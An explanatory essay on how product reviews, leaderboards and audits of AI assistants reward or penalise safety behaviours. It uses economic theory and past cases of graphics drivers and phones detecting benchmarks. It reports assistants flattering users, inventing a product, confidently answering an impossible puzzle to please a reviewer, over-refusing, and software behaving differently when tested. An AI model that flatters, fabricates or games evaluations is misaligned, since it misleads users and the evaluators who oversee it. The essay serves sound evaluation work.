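# How reviews and rankings of AI assistants affect AI companies' safety choices

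## What gets compared, and which safety behaviours a comparison can reward

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in conversation. It runs on a model, which the company trains and periodically replaces. Journalists, consumer associations, researchers and specialist firms publish comparisons of these assistants, and people who cannot test a dozen products themselves use the results to choose one. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude (December 2026)* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), a guide from a small British site, notes that Google advertises its Gemini 4 Neon model as ranking first on a coding index. A company that wants to win such comparisons has a reason to build what the judges like. Some of what judges like or dislike affects safety: how readily an assistant declines a request, whether it tells users what they want to hear, and how sure it sounds.

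### One request, four answers

A user might tell four assistants that they have felt well for three months, are stopping their antidepressant tonight, and would like to hear that this is a good decision. The first assistant declines to give medical advice and suggests seeing a doctor. The second congratulates the user on listening to their body. The third says flatly that the drug clears the body within days and that stopping at once is fine. The fourth explains that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse and that prescribers usually lower the dose in steps. It asks which drug and dose the user takes, and suggests continuing to take it as prescribed until they have spoken to the prescriber or a pharmacist.

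A reviewer with five minutes and no medical training can judge only the text of the four answers. She can confidently mark down the refusal because it didn't help her. The flattering answer reads as warm, and the overconfident one is short, direct and sounds expert. The careful answer has a fair chance of rating well, especially with a reviewer who values thoroughness, but it is longer, contradicts the user, and asks for details she may not bother to invent. The answers differ most in what would happen over the next few weeks to someone who acted on them, which she can't observe because she has only five minutes and isn't taking the medicine. A pharmacist could easily sort the answers in the same five minutes. The result therefore depends heavily on who judges the answers, what material they have, and how much time has passed.

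### The kinds of comparison

A buying guide is an article that tests several assistants and helps the reader pick one. TechTarget's *The best AI chatbots for 2026* tested assistants with a single question, how rock-and-roll music had changed in 40 years, and compared them on response quality, reliability, rate limits, interface, support, price and notable features. None of these criteria concerns safety directly, and a question about rock music gives an assistant no reason to refuse and little opportunity to flatter. The writer did praise Gemini for warning that it makes mistakes, and faulted ChatGPT for not indicating how accurate a response was, so a guide can reward an assistant for seeming candid without testing how well founded its warnings are. For Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Claude Opus 5.5 with 5 everyday prompts*, one journalist used five prompts, and the page may earn commission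 when readers buy through its links. Reviewers for guides like these judge assistants by reading their answers and don't check later what came of those answers. Florent Daudens of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, argues in Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* that quick "vibe checks" of this sort capture a preference for style and cannot show which model is more accurate.

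Consumer bodies use subject experts. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a September 2025 test by the British consumer association Which?. Staff put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, and experts marked the 228 recorded answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Each subject area included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. One asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", when the yearly limit for that tax-free savings account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on the full £25,000 without correcting the figure, an error that a casual reviewer could easily have missed.

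Even when experts do the marking, an overall score can hide a low mark in one category. In July 2026 Which? put 15 money questions to the free versions of five tools and gave up to 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility. ChatGPT and Perplexity tied on 60% overall, although Perplexity scored only 47% for ethical responsibility against ChatGPT's 54%. Perplexity's better marks for honesty and clarity made up most of the difference, and rounding hid the rest. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites Gemini's first place among the chatbots in that test as one reason for recommending Gemini.

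In a public audit, an outside body puts fixed questions to named assistants and publishes their failures. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an audit by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact checks. To pass, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sourcing accurately in the body, and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots passed about three-quarters of the time. One Meta AI answer did not pass because it presented a fabricated magazine report as real and only raised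 doubts in its sixth paragraph.

What a failure rate means depends on coding rules of this kind. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a larger audit, in which the evaluation firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Of their answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. A reader who sees only the 90% figure could greatly overestimate how often the assistants get facts wrong.

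On a vote leaderboard, users judge the answers. Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs the best-known one. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and chooses the better one, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. Only votes cast before the user sees the names count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and a statistical model turns them into ratings. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 3,086,586 votes on 427 models in its main text ranking. With that many votes, the ranking depends much less on luck than a single reviewer's test of five prompts. But people can still vote as soon as they have read the answers, and they need no expertise. The person voting on answers to the antidepressant question may be the one hoping for a yes.

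Benchmark indexes don't involve users. They combine a model's results on many standard tests, most of which have an answer key or a fixed marking procedure, into one number. The research group Epoch AI describes its index as an aggregate measure of capability, and OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Capability is what a model can do when set a task, but a model that can write the careful answer about antidepressants may still write the flattering one for a hopeful user.

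### The behaviours, and why counting them misleads

Five behaviours recur in arguments about what comparisons reward. Each does damage in some cases, but in others it does little or none, or is what the assistant should do.

| Behaviour | Definition | Where it does harm | Where it is harmless or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining all or part of a request on grounds of safety or policy | A parent asks what to do about a child's accidental overdose | Someone asks for help with a poisoning |
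| Over-refusal | Refusing a request that was harmless | A nurse cannot get the maximum safe dose of a drug | A user wants a joke about pills, rephrases, and gets it |
| Abstention | Declining to answer because the assistant does not know | The fact was one search away | The only alternative was to make something up |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests | The assistant applauds the plan to stop the drug tonight | The assistant overpraises a birthday rhyme |
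| Overconfidence | Stating answers with more certainty than their accuracy warrants | The assistant asserts that stopping at once is fine | The question is film trivia and nothing depends on it |

Sycophancy and overconfidence are faults by definition, even when they do no harm. A judge can see only agreement or a firm tone, and these are correct when the user is right or the evidence is strong. All five tools in the July Which? test explained fairly accurately how equity release works, and more hedging about the basics would have made those answers worse. But when asked for the best savings rates on the market, ChatGPT invented a product, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three could not identify the best rates. A marker who scores only usefulness might rank the invented product above an honest failure to find the best rates.

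Refusals cause the most confusion, because people count them. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are dangerous. Assistant A refuses 8 dangerous requests and 12 harmless ones. Assistant B refuses 9 dangerous requests and 3 harmless ones, so it refuses less often than A but is both safer and more helpful. Assistant C refuses 12 requests, as B does, but only 2 of them are dangerous, so it answers 8 dangerous requests while B answers 1. The number of refusals therefore doesn't show how safe an assistant is. In *The Best AI Chatbots in 2026 (Compared and Ranked)*, the newsletter site Dupple marks Gemini down because it "refuses or hedges on more prompts than its rivals". That may be a fair complaint about over-refusal, but Gemini may also be declining requests that its rivals should have declined.

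### What a buyer can find out

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. *Search* qualities can be checked before purchase, such as the price of a subscription or the look of an app. *Experience* qualities become clear in use, such as whether an assistant suits one's own way of writing or how soon one reaches its usage limit. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence* qualities, which matter to the buyer but can be judged only with costly information beyond what ordinary use reveals. In their example, a patient whose appendix has been removed cannot tell whether it was diseased, and therefore whether the operation was worthwhile.

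Safety behaviours are spread unevenly across these categories. A user notices the inconvenience of a refusal or an abstention at once, but not any injury or mistake it prevented. With sycophancy and overconfidence, the user enjoys the answer first. Any harm comes later, and the user may never connect it with the answer. Users do discover some errors. A saver who followed the £25,000 advice might eventually hear from the tax authority, in which case accuracy works like an experience quality with a long delay. When an assistant helps a poisoner, the victim is someone other than the customer, so even a perfectly informed buyer might give that harm no weight when choosing a subscription.

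Consumer bodies and auditors pay for the costly information that Darby and Karni had in mind. NewsGuard's fact checks and the experts on the Which? legal and money helplines provide it, and once the results are public, readers can consult them before choosing an assistant, as with any search quality. But they can do this only for the questions tested. Google told Which? that 15 queries were not a representative sample, and told NPR that its queries were "rare". That objection is fair for everyday quality but weaker for safety, because dangerous requests are usually rare.

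### Why rewarding one quality can cost another

A comparison that scores only visible qualities can also change the hidden ones. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when this happens. They start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to give up developing pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills in order to drill what the tests covered.

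In the economists' model a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure, t₁, and one the employer cannot, t₂. The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer B(t₁, t₂). The employer pays α for each unit of measured performance, and the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on each task, C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how fast each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The important term is C₁₂, which shows how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, so a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, and the best reward shrinks, sometimes to zero or below. When C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and there is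 more reason to reward the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if the unmeasured task is indispensable and the worker can shift effort freely between the two, the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for performance.

An example with invented numbers applies this to an AI assistant. A company has ten units of effort for its next release. It puts *a* units into appeal (tone, layout, quick and willing answers) and the other 10 − *a* into checking whether the advice is sound. Users need both, so their benefit is the product of the two. A company that cares only about that benefit splits the effort evenly, and users get 5 × 5 = 25. If a leaderboard that measures only appeal then brings the company a gain of *k* for each unit of appeal, the company still values users' benefit as much as before, but it now maximises that benefit plus the leaderboard gain, *a*(10 − *a*) +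 *ka*, which gives *a* = 5 + *k*/2. With *k* at 4, it puts seven units into appeal and three into checking, and users get 21. With *k* at 10, all the effort goes into appeal and users get nothing.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. Suppose instead that the leaderboard prompts the company to build a search tool that shows its sources, which reviewers like (the TechTarget writer appreciated Perplexity's citations), and that the tool halves the effort needed to check an answer. Even if seven units still went into appeal, the other three would now do six units' worth of checking, and users would get 42. A company that can afford more staff can also exceed the fixed total of ten, but this won't remove every conflict between the tasks, because an assistant cannot both endorse the user's decision and question it in the same answer.

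The analogy is imperfect because Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer chooses α and can lower it when the reward does damage, whereas nobody sets how much first place on a leaderboard is worth to an AI company. Other remedies from the same theory remain, such as finding a way to measure the neglected task or restricting by rule what the agent may do. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from industrial sales forces and fast-food franchises, so whether appeal and safety compete inside an AI company has to be established case by case.

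### Three questions for any comparison

1. **Does the comparison reward the behaviour?** This is a matter of its questions, its judges and its scoring. Thirty questions about propaganda can expose an assistant that accepts a false premise, while one about rock music will say very little on that score.
2. **Does the company respond?** A reward that no one at the company acts on changes nothing. LMArena, as Arena then called itself, told its users that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. It is well placed to know, since developers test unreleased models on its site, but it also earns its living by selling evaluations to them.
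3. **Does the response make users less safe?** A company may react to a ranking by cutting over-refusals, which helps users, or by cutting refusals of every kind, which may not.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. NPR also tested the AI summaries that appear above search results, and found that those in Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk the false stories most of the time. NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, and Bing no longer generates a summary for them. So the fault counted against Bing in the audit, and Microsoft responded. Users who type those queries are probably better off, because across the search engines tested, the summaries failed to debunk falsehoods more often than the ordinary links did. Finding out whether Bing would handle new false stories any better would require testing it with new queries.

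## What ratings did to graphics cards, phones, cars and restaurants

Makers of other products competed for public scores long before AI companies did, and outsiders have since studied the effects. Some makers built products that detected when they were being tested. Others made real changes to their products, and in the best-documented case, cars, people became less likely to die in them.

### Products that recognised the test

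A graphics card draws the images in a computer game. It relies on a driver, software from the card's maker that passes the game's instructions to the card. In 2001 reviewers often compared cards by how fast they ran the shooting game Quake III Arena. The hardware site HardOCP called the game "the de facto 3D benchmark in the world", in a passage that JT Smith reposted on Linux.com.

HardOCP suspected that the driver for ATI's new Radeon 8500 card gave Quake III special treatment. To test this, HardOCP used a small program to change every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack". The renamed game ran about 15% slower on the same machine with the same driver, the technology site Neowin reported. According to Shacknews' *ATI & Ducks*, the driver looked for the letters "uake" in the name of the running program. Weinand explains in *RADEON 8500* that the older driver automatically reduced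 the quality of the game's textures, the images that cover surfaces, which left the card with less work.

The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that a card and its driver are one package, that every designer trades image quality against speed, and that players would not notice the loss. That is a reasonable defence of the trade, but not of hiding it from people who were comparing cards by speed. ATI removed the reduction in image quality after the criticism. *ATI's Radeon 8500* (Shimpi, 14 November 2001) found that the card's image quality now matched its Nvidia rival's and that their speeds differed by less than 4%. According to ATI, its other improvements for Quake III now worked in every game built on the same engine. Improvements of that kind benefit buyers and don't depend on the program's name.

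Two years later the test was 3DMark03, a program from the Finnish company Futuremark that renders fixed scenes and scores the card. Journalists at ExtremeTech noticed that Nvidia's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra was well ahead of ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro in 3DMark03 but about level with it in real games, according to a Neowin repost of their article. Members of Futuremark's paid testing programme had a developer's version that let them steer the camera. When they left the standard camera path, parts of the scene looked wrong.

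Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) describes eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers detected the benchmark. In one, the driver recognised a small program that draws the sky and cut the sky off just outside the standard camera's view, so that the card never drew the rest. In another, it recognised the program that draws water and replaced it with a faster one whose output looked similar but not identical. Futuremark altered the benchmark's code without changing the card's workload. In most cases a trivial edit, such as swapping two registers (the slots that hold values during a calculation), stopped the detection. The score of a test system with the Nvidia card fell by 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1%, which is the difference as a percentage of the lower score. An ATI card's score fell by 1.9%, nearly all of it in one scene that ATI's driver had also detected.

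Futuremark released the altered version as a patch and called Nvidia's methods cheating. Eleven days later it backed away from that accusation in a joint statement with Nvidia (The Register, 2003). Hardware makers helped fund 3DMark by joining the testing programme, which Nvidia had recently left. It is unknown whether money influenced Futuremark's retreat. Either way, the two scores did not change, and readers had better reason to rely on them than on Futuremark's changing description.

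In 2013, Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone ran certain benchmarks at a speed that no game could reach. A user of the Beyond3D forum spotted this, and Klug and Shimpi (2013) confirmed it on the international version of the phone in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*. The graphics chip ran at 480 MHz in even the most demanding games they tried, but at 532 MHz in the benchmarks AnTuTu, Quadrant and GLBenchmark 2.5.1. It ran at only 480 MHz in a newer version of GLBenchmark that had a different name but identical low-level tests. The phone scored about 14% higher on one of those tests in the older version. Klug and Shimpi also found a list of benchmark names and the label "BenchmarkBooster" inside a Samsung system app.

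Samsung denied that it had meant to improve benchmark results. It said the higher speed was also available to apps such as its browser, gallery, video player and camera. When Shimpi and Klug (2013) tested these apps in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, only the camera went above 266 MHz, and it reached 532 MHz for a second at most. They accepted Samsung's explanation that it limited games to a lower speed because of heat. But that explanation also implies that the benchmark score reflected a speed the phone could not sensibly sustain during games.

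In all three cases, testers changed a detail that should not have affected the score (a name, two registers, a version number) and checked whether it did. An evaluator can test an AI assistant the same way by rewording the questions.

### Crash tests and deaths on the road

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has crash-tested new cars and published the results since the late 1970s, and it later began rating cars from one to five stars. Raw death rates are a poor test of whether cars with good scores are safer, because they mostly reflect who drives the car. A sports car popular with young men may have many fatal crashes even if it protects its occupants well.

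Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both cars are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which driver had been more careful. He found 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts, at least one of them died, and NHTSA had tested both models or near-identical ones. He used the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate how many deaths to expect in each group of cars, and compared that with the actual number.

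In 125 of the collisions, one car had put more than 56 g of deceleration on the dummy's chest in the test and the other had put 56 g or less. In the cars with the worse score 80 drivers died, against 68.2 expected. In the cars with the better score 74 died, against 77.6 expected. The reduction in risk is therefore

1 − (74/77.6) / (80/68.2) = 0.19, or 19%.

Drivers in cars with a good composite score for the head, chest and leg measurements had on average a 20 to 25% lower risk of death than drivers in cars of equal weight with a poor score. Test results improved over model years 1979 to 1991, and the risk of death for belted drivers in head-on collisions also fell by about 20 to 25%. Kahane notes that he cannot tell from his statistics how much of that fall the test programme caused. Carmakers did pay attention to the programme, though. They told GAO, the office that audits federal programmes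 for the US Congress, that crash-test results had become an important marketing tool (*Vehicle Safety*, 2005).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, runs its own crash tests. In 2012 nearly every new car was earning the top rating, "good", in its main frontal test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes, so IIHS added a harder test. In the small-overlap test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front, as it might hit a tree or a pole. The impact largely misses the beams that normally absorb a frontal crash, so the passenger compartment has to withstand most of the force.

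When IIHS began its small overlap frontal crash test, only about 10% of the vehicles tested were rated good and 40% were rated poor, according to *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023). By 2023 virtually every vehicle tested was rated good. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for age, sex, vehicle type and weight. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated "acceptable", the next grade down, and 5% for "marginal", which could be chance. Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so these percentages cover all frontal crashes, and the benefit in the kind of crash the test imitates is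 probably larger. For the older frontal test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) had estimated a much larger effect in head-on crashes, 74% lower odds of a driver's death, but with a margin of error from 28 to 91%.

IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its tests saved a total of 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen. The estimate may be too high, because some of that rise might have happened without the tests, through regulation or ordinary engineering progress, and because IIHS is assessing its own programme. Even a much smaller number of lives saved would be a large benefit for a programme that cost its insurers $600 million over those years.

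### Stronger on the tested side

IIHS had run the small-overlap test only on the driver side, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson performed at a good level on the passenger side. Three were acceptable, two were marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than its driver side, and the door came open. When engineers took off the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still let the barrier in substantially further on the passenger side, so a visual inspection would have missed the problem.

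The RAV4 also went through the older frontal test on its passenger side and did well enough for a good rating. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller explained that carmakers sell many models in countries that drive on the left, where testers run the older test on the other side of the car. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test. The passenger seat was therefore well protected in the type of crash that the older test covers, but badly protected in small-overlap crashes, which nobody tested on that side.

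The 2016 tests show that passengers missed an improvement that drivers got, but not that passengers became less safe than before. This is milder than the multitask argument's worst case, in which a reward for one task draws effort away from another. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reported that, from the 2018 model year, a vehicle needed a good or acceptable result on the passenger's side to win the institute's highest award. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reported that five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating in a later round.

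### When five stars informed buyers badly

The government's crash-test ratings became less effective over time. GAO found that more than 95% of the vehicles NHTSA crash-tested in 2004 got four or five stars, so the ratings did little to help buyers choose between cars or to give carmakers a reason to improve.

NHTSA's stars could also mislead buyers. IIHS gave 27 vehicles its lowest rating for side crashes, mainly because they had no side airbags, but NHTSA gave 21 of them four or five stars. NHTSA's test used a low barrier about the size and weight of a compact car, while the IIHS barrier imitated an SUV. NHTSA also left head injuries out of its star calculation, although it estimated that nearly 60% of the people killed in serious side crashes in 2002 had suffered brain injuries. It published separate stars for each seat and type of crash, while the other programmes GAO examined combined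 at least some of their results to make them easier to follow. Simplifying the display would not have given buyers the missing information about head injuries.

Some of the harm fell on people outside the rated car. In NHTSA's frontal test each vehicle hits a fixed wall, so a heavy SUV must absorb more energy than a small car. Some experts told GAO that manufacturers had stiffened the fronts of large vehicles to score well, which makes them more dangerous to whatever they hit. Buyers who looked only at the star ratings would not have seen this danger.

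### Restaurants that cleaned up, surgeons who turned patients away

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years without requiring restaurants to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied inspections and quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, along with hospital admissions across California. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which helped Jin and Leslie separate its effect from other changes.

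Jin and Leslie estimate that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B on average. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and found a 20% fall. Daniel Ho and colleagues disputed that figure in a 2019 reanalysis. Without it, the evidence that kitchens became cleaner, and not just better graded, is weaker, but the revenue finding is unaffected.

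Report cards on heart surgeons had a worse result. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. In 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania published both kinds. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that the adjustment leaves out. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

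An example with invented numbers shows why this can look like progress. A surgeon sees 100 patients. Of the 80 who are moderately ill, 2% die if she operates. Of the 20 who are severely ill, 10% die with the operation and 25% without it. If she operates on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average and her published death rate is 3.6%. If she turns the severely ill away, her published rate drops to 2%, but an average of 6.6 of the 100 patients die. Turning them away stops improving her published rate only if that rate is fully adjusted for how ill her patients were.

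Earlier studies had reported dramatic improvements in New York, but most had looked only at patients who got the operation. Dranove and colleagues also followed elderly Medicare patients who reached hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons cannot choose who is in that group. The economists compared trends in treatment, cost and health in the two states with those in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. The report cards improved the match between patients and hospitals, as their supporters had wanted. They also increased the number of bypass operations while shifting them from sicker patients to healthier ones. Costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that, at least in the short run, the cards did more harm than good.

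### What the successful ratings had, and what AI assistants lack

A test of an AI assistant works better if the assistant cannot recognise it, because software can behave one way in the test and another way outside it, as the graphics drivers did. A carmaker that knows every detail of a crash test still has to build a car that withstands it, but hiding part of the test helps even with cars. For its roof-strength test, IIHS chose at random which side to press, so that makers had to strengthen both, Kelsey Mays of Cars.com reported. Arena offers some of this protection for AI assistants, because visitors type their own requests and companies cannot prepare for a fixed list. Companies can still rehearse, as Meta did by trying private variants of a model there before a release. An audit with fixed questions gives less protection once the company has seen them, as Microsoft had when it dealt with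 the queries from NPR.

**Independent funding makes it easier for a tester to criticize a maker.** IIHS is funded by insurers, who save money when fewer people get hurt. Futuremark depended partly on fees from the companies it scored. Among the organizations that compare AI assistants, Which? is closer to IIHS, and Arena, whose customers are developers, is closer to Futuremark. Futuremark's audit was still good work, so a financial tie is a reason to look for a second tester, not proof that a ranking is wrong.

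AI assistants are furthest behind on having an outcome that somebody can check. Kahane could compare crash-test scores with deaths because NHTSA records every fatal crash and the cars involved. No comparable public record shows which assistant people consulted before they stopped a medicine or lost their savings, or how many others asked the same question and came to no harm. Although an evaluator can show that an assistant gave dangerous advice in a test, they cannot yet show that people who use a better-rated assistant are safer.

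**Grades work better when people see them as they choose.** Los Angeles had long inspected its restaurants, but their revenue began to follow hygiene only once grade cards appeared in their windows. Letting businesses decide whether to display their grades works less reliably. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that after Maricopa County, Arizona, made restaurant grades voluntary in 2011, restaurants agreed to have them posted online after only 58% of inspections. Some organisations now publish safety scores for AI companies, but people don't normally see them when they download an assistant. Advertisements that an assistant ranks first on a capability benchmark are easier to find.

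A rating also has to describe the product people are using. IIHS's poor rating of the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer applied to every Blazer built from 1995 to 2004. A company can replace the model behind an AI assistant within months and keep the assistant's name, so a rating from July may describe a model that few people still use in December.

The surgeons' report cards met several of these conditions. State agencies published them, and death is an outcome anyone can check. They still did harm, because surgeons could influence which patients were counted. Similarly, if a safety score counts only harmful answers, an AI assistant can improve its score by refusing every hard medical question, including those from people who have nowhere else to ask. Dranove and colleagues avoided this kind of mistake by counting patients who never had the operation, and an evaluator can avoid it by scoring the outcome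 of every request, including those the assistant refuses.

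## Checking what product reviews and buying guides reward

Few buying guides explain in full how they score assistants, so readers have to work out from the test prompts, verdicts and small print whether a guide favours assistants that refuse too little, flatter their users or sound too sure. This takes some patience, but readers can do it without access to the assistants.

### How to audit a guide

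1. List the criteria and their weights, including any that appear only in the verdicts. If the guide gives marks, remove one criterion at a time and see whether the order changes. A criterion on which every assistant scores about the same can't affect the order, however much weight it has.
2. Read each test prompt and ask what an unsafe assistant would have got wrong. If the answer is nothing, that prompt did not test safety.
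3. Find every answer in which an assistant refused, added a caveat, admitted ignorance or made a fluent mistake. Note whether it won or lost, and the reviewer's reason. Check whether a missing answer cost the assistant marks or simply dropped out of the average.
4. Count the prompts, the number of times the tester put each one to each assistant, and the people who marked the answers. Note whether the markers knew the subject, and whether they knew which assistant had written what.
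5. Look for the publisher's income from links, from licences to AI companies, and from advice of its own that competes with theirs. Then ask whether any of that income depends on which assistant wins.

### Three face-offs at Tom's Guide

Tom's Guide's *AI Face-Off* is an index of contests between assistants, many of them run by the site's AI editor, Amanda Caswell. Three of her contests between ChatGPT and Claude, each with seven prompts, show what can win a round.

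In the Tom's Guide article *I tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with real-life prompts*, Caswell asked both assistants about a friend's shaky engagement, the safety of seed oils, writing a novel in three or four free hours a week, and similar problems. She gave no scoring weights. ChatGPT won five rounds to two, and she used the word "actionable" in three of its five winning verdicts. Claude lost the seed-oil round with an answer she found broader and more philosophical.

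One prompt in that contest directly concerned safety. A person with a blood pressure of 150/95, whose doctor wanted to prescribe medication, asked whether it was reasonable to try diet and fasting for a few months first. ChatGPT gave typical blood pressure reductions from lifestyle changes and proposed a middle course. Claude explained why research on populations and a doctor's personal advice can differ, and supplied questions to ask the doctor. Caswell preferred ChatGPT's answer, which also suggested talking to the doctor, and called it "the safer and more practical response". She therefore gave credit for caution, but she did not report asking a clinician, and whether a middle course is safe depends on details such as how long the patient delays the medication.

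Thoroughness did better in Tom's Guide's *7-0 wipeout*, in which Claude Opus 4.7 beat ChatGPT-5.5 in every round of a mathematics and science test. In four of the seven rounds, Caswell thought both answers were correct but preferred Claude's because it went deeper. ChatGPT lost another round by confidently giving a wrong answer. Caswell asked how many ways five people can sit in a row if A is not at either end, B is exactly two seats from C, D is immediately to the left of E, and C is not next to A. No arrangement works, because the conditions on B, C, D and E force A to sit between B and C, and so next to C. ChatGPT listed two arrangements anyway. Caswell gave Claude the round "for being honest" and complained that ChatGPT had tried to please her.

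She could judge that puzzle because anyone can check it with a pencil. The physics round, which was harder to mark, was to estimate how much the length of the Earth's rotation would change if 8 billion people boarded a train running east around the equator at 100 km/h. ChatGPT estimated 1.3 nanoseconds and Claude 1.03. Caswell chose Claude for using the more precise formula, that of a solid sphere, which assumes that the Earth is equally dense throughout. But the Earth's core is much denser than its crust. Its moment of inertia, or resistance to a change in spin, has been measured at about 0.33MR², where M is its mass and R its radius, while a uniform sphere has 0.4MR². The measured value gives a change of about 1.25 nanoseconds, so ChatGPT's estimate was closer.

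Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT vs. Claude*, the final of the site's 2026 "AI Madness" tournament, rewarded candour in one round and may have discouraged it in another. Caswell asked both assistants to compare two marketing events. Claude said it could find no public record of one of them, and she gave it the round for that. Earlier she had asked each assistant to describe a past decision it had made that turned out badly. She praised Claude's "authentic reconstruction of its internal logic", although nothing in the test could show whether the account was true. An assistant that said it had no record of such a decision would probably have lost that round.

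None of the 21 prompts in these three contests asks for anything dangerous, so the contests neither rewarded assistants for refusing dangerous requests nor penalized them for lacking safeguards.

The scores are also weaker evidence than they look. If two assistants were equally good and each round were a coin toss, one of them would win by 5–2 or more 45% of the time. A 7–0 result would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time, but a judge who likes thorough answers can produce one without chance, because her preference affects every round.

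### Criteria in other guides

Some guides reward qualities that have little to do with whether an answer is sound. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-5.2 vs Claude 4.6 Opus in 9 tough challenges*, Caswell wanted the most "human" answers as well as the right ones. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Cheat Sheet* tells readers that they want an assistant that respects their privacy and can "maybe even hold your hand through a tough day". Wanting comfort is reasonable, but a reviewer who looks for it without checking what the assistant agrees to may reward sycophancy. The software company Zapier looks for good answers "with fluency and decent accuracy", which sets a low bar for accuracy. TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) put one question about a heat pump in Sacramento to four assistants and listed the time each took as its first measure. The article is labeled "AI-generated,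 human-reviewed", so readers cannot tell how much of it an AI wrote.

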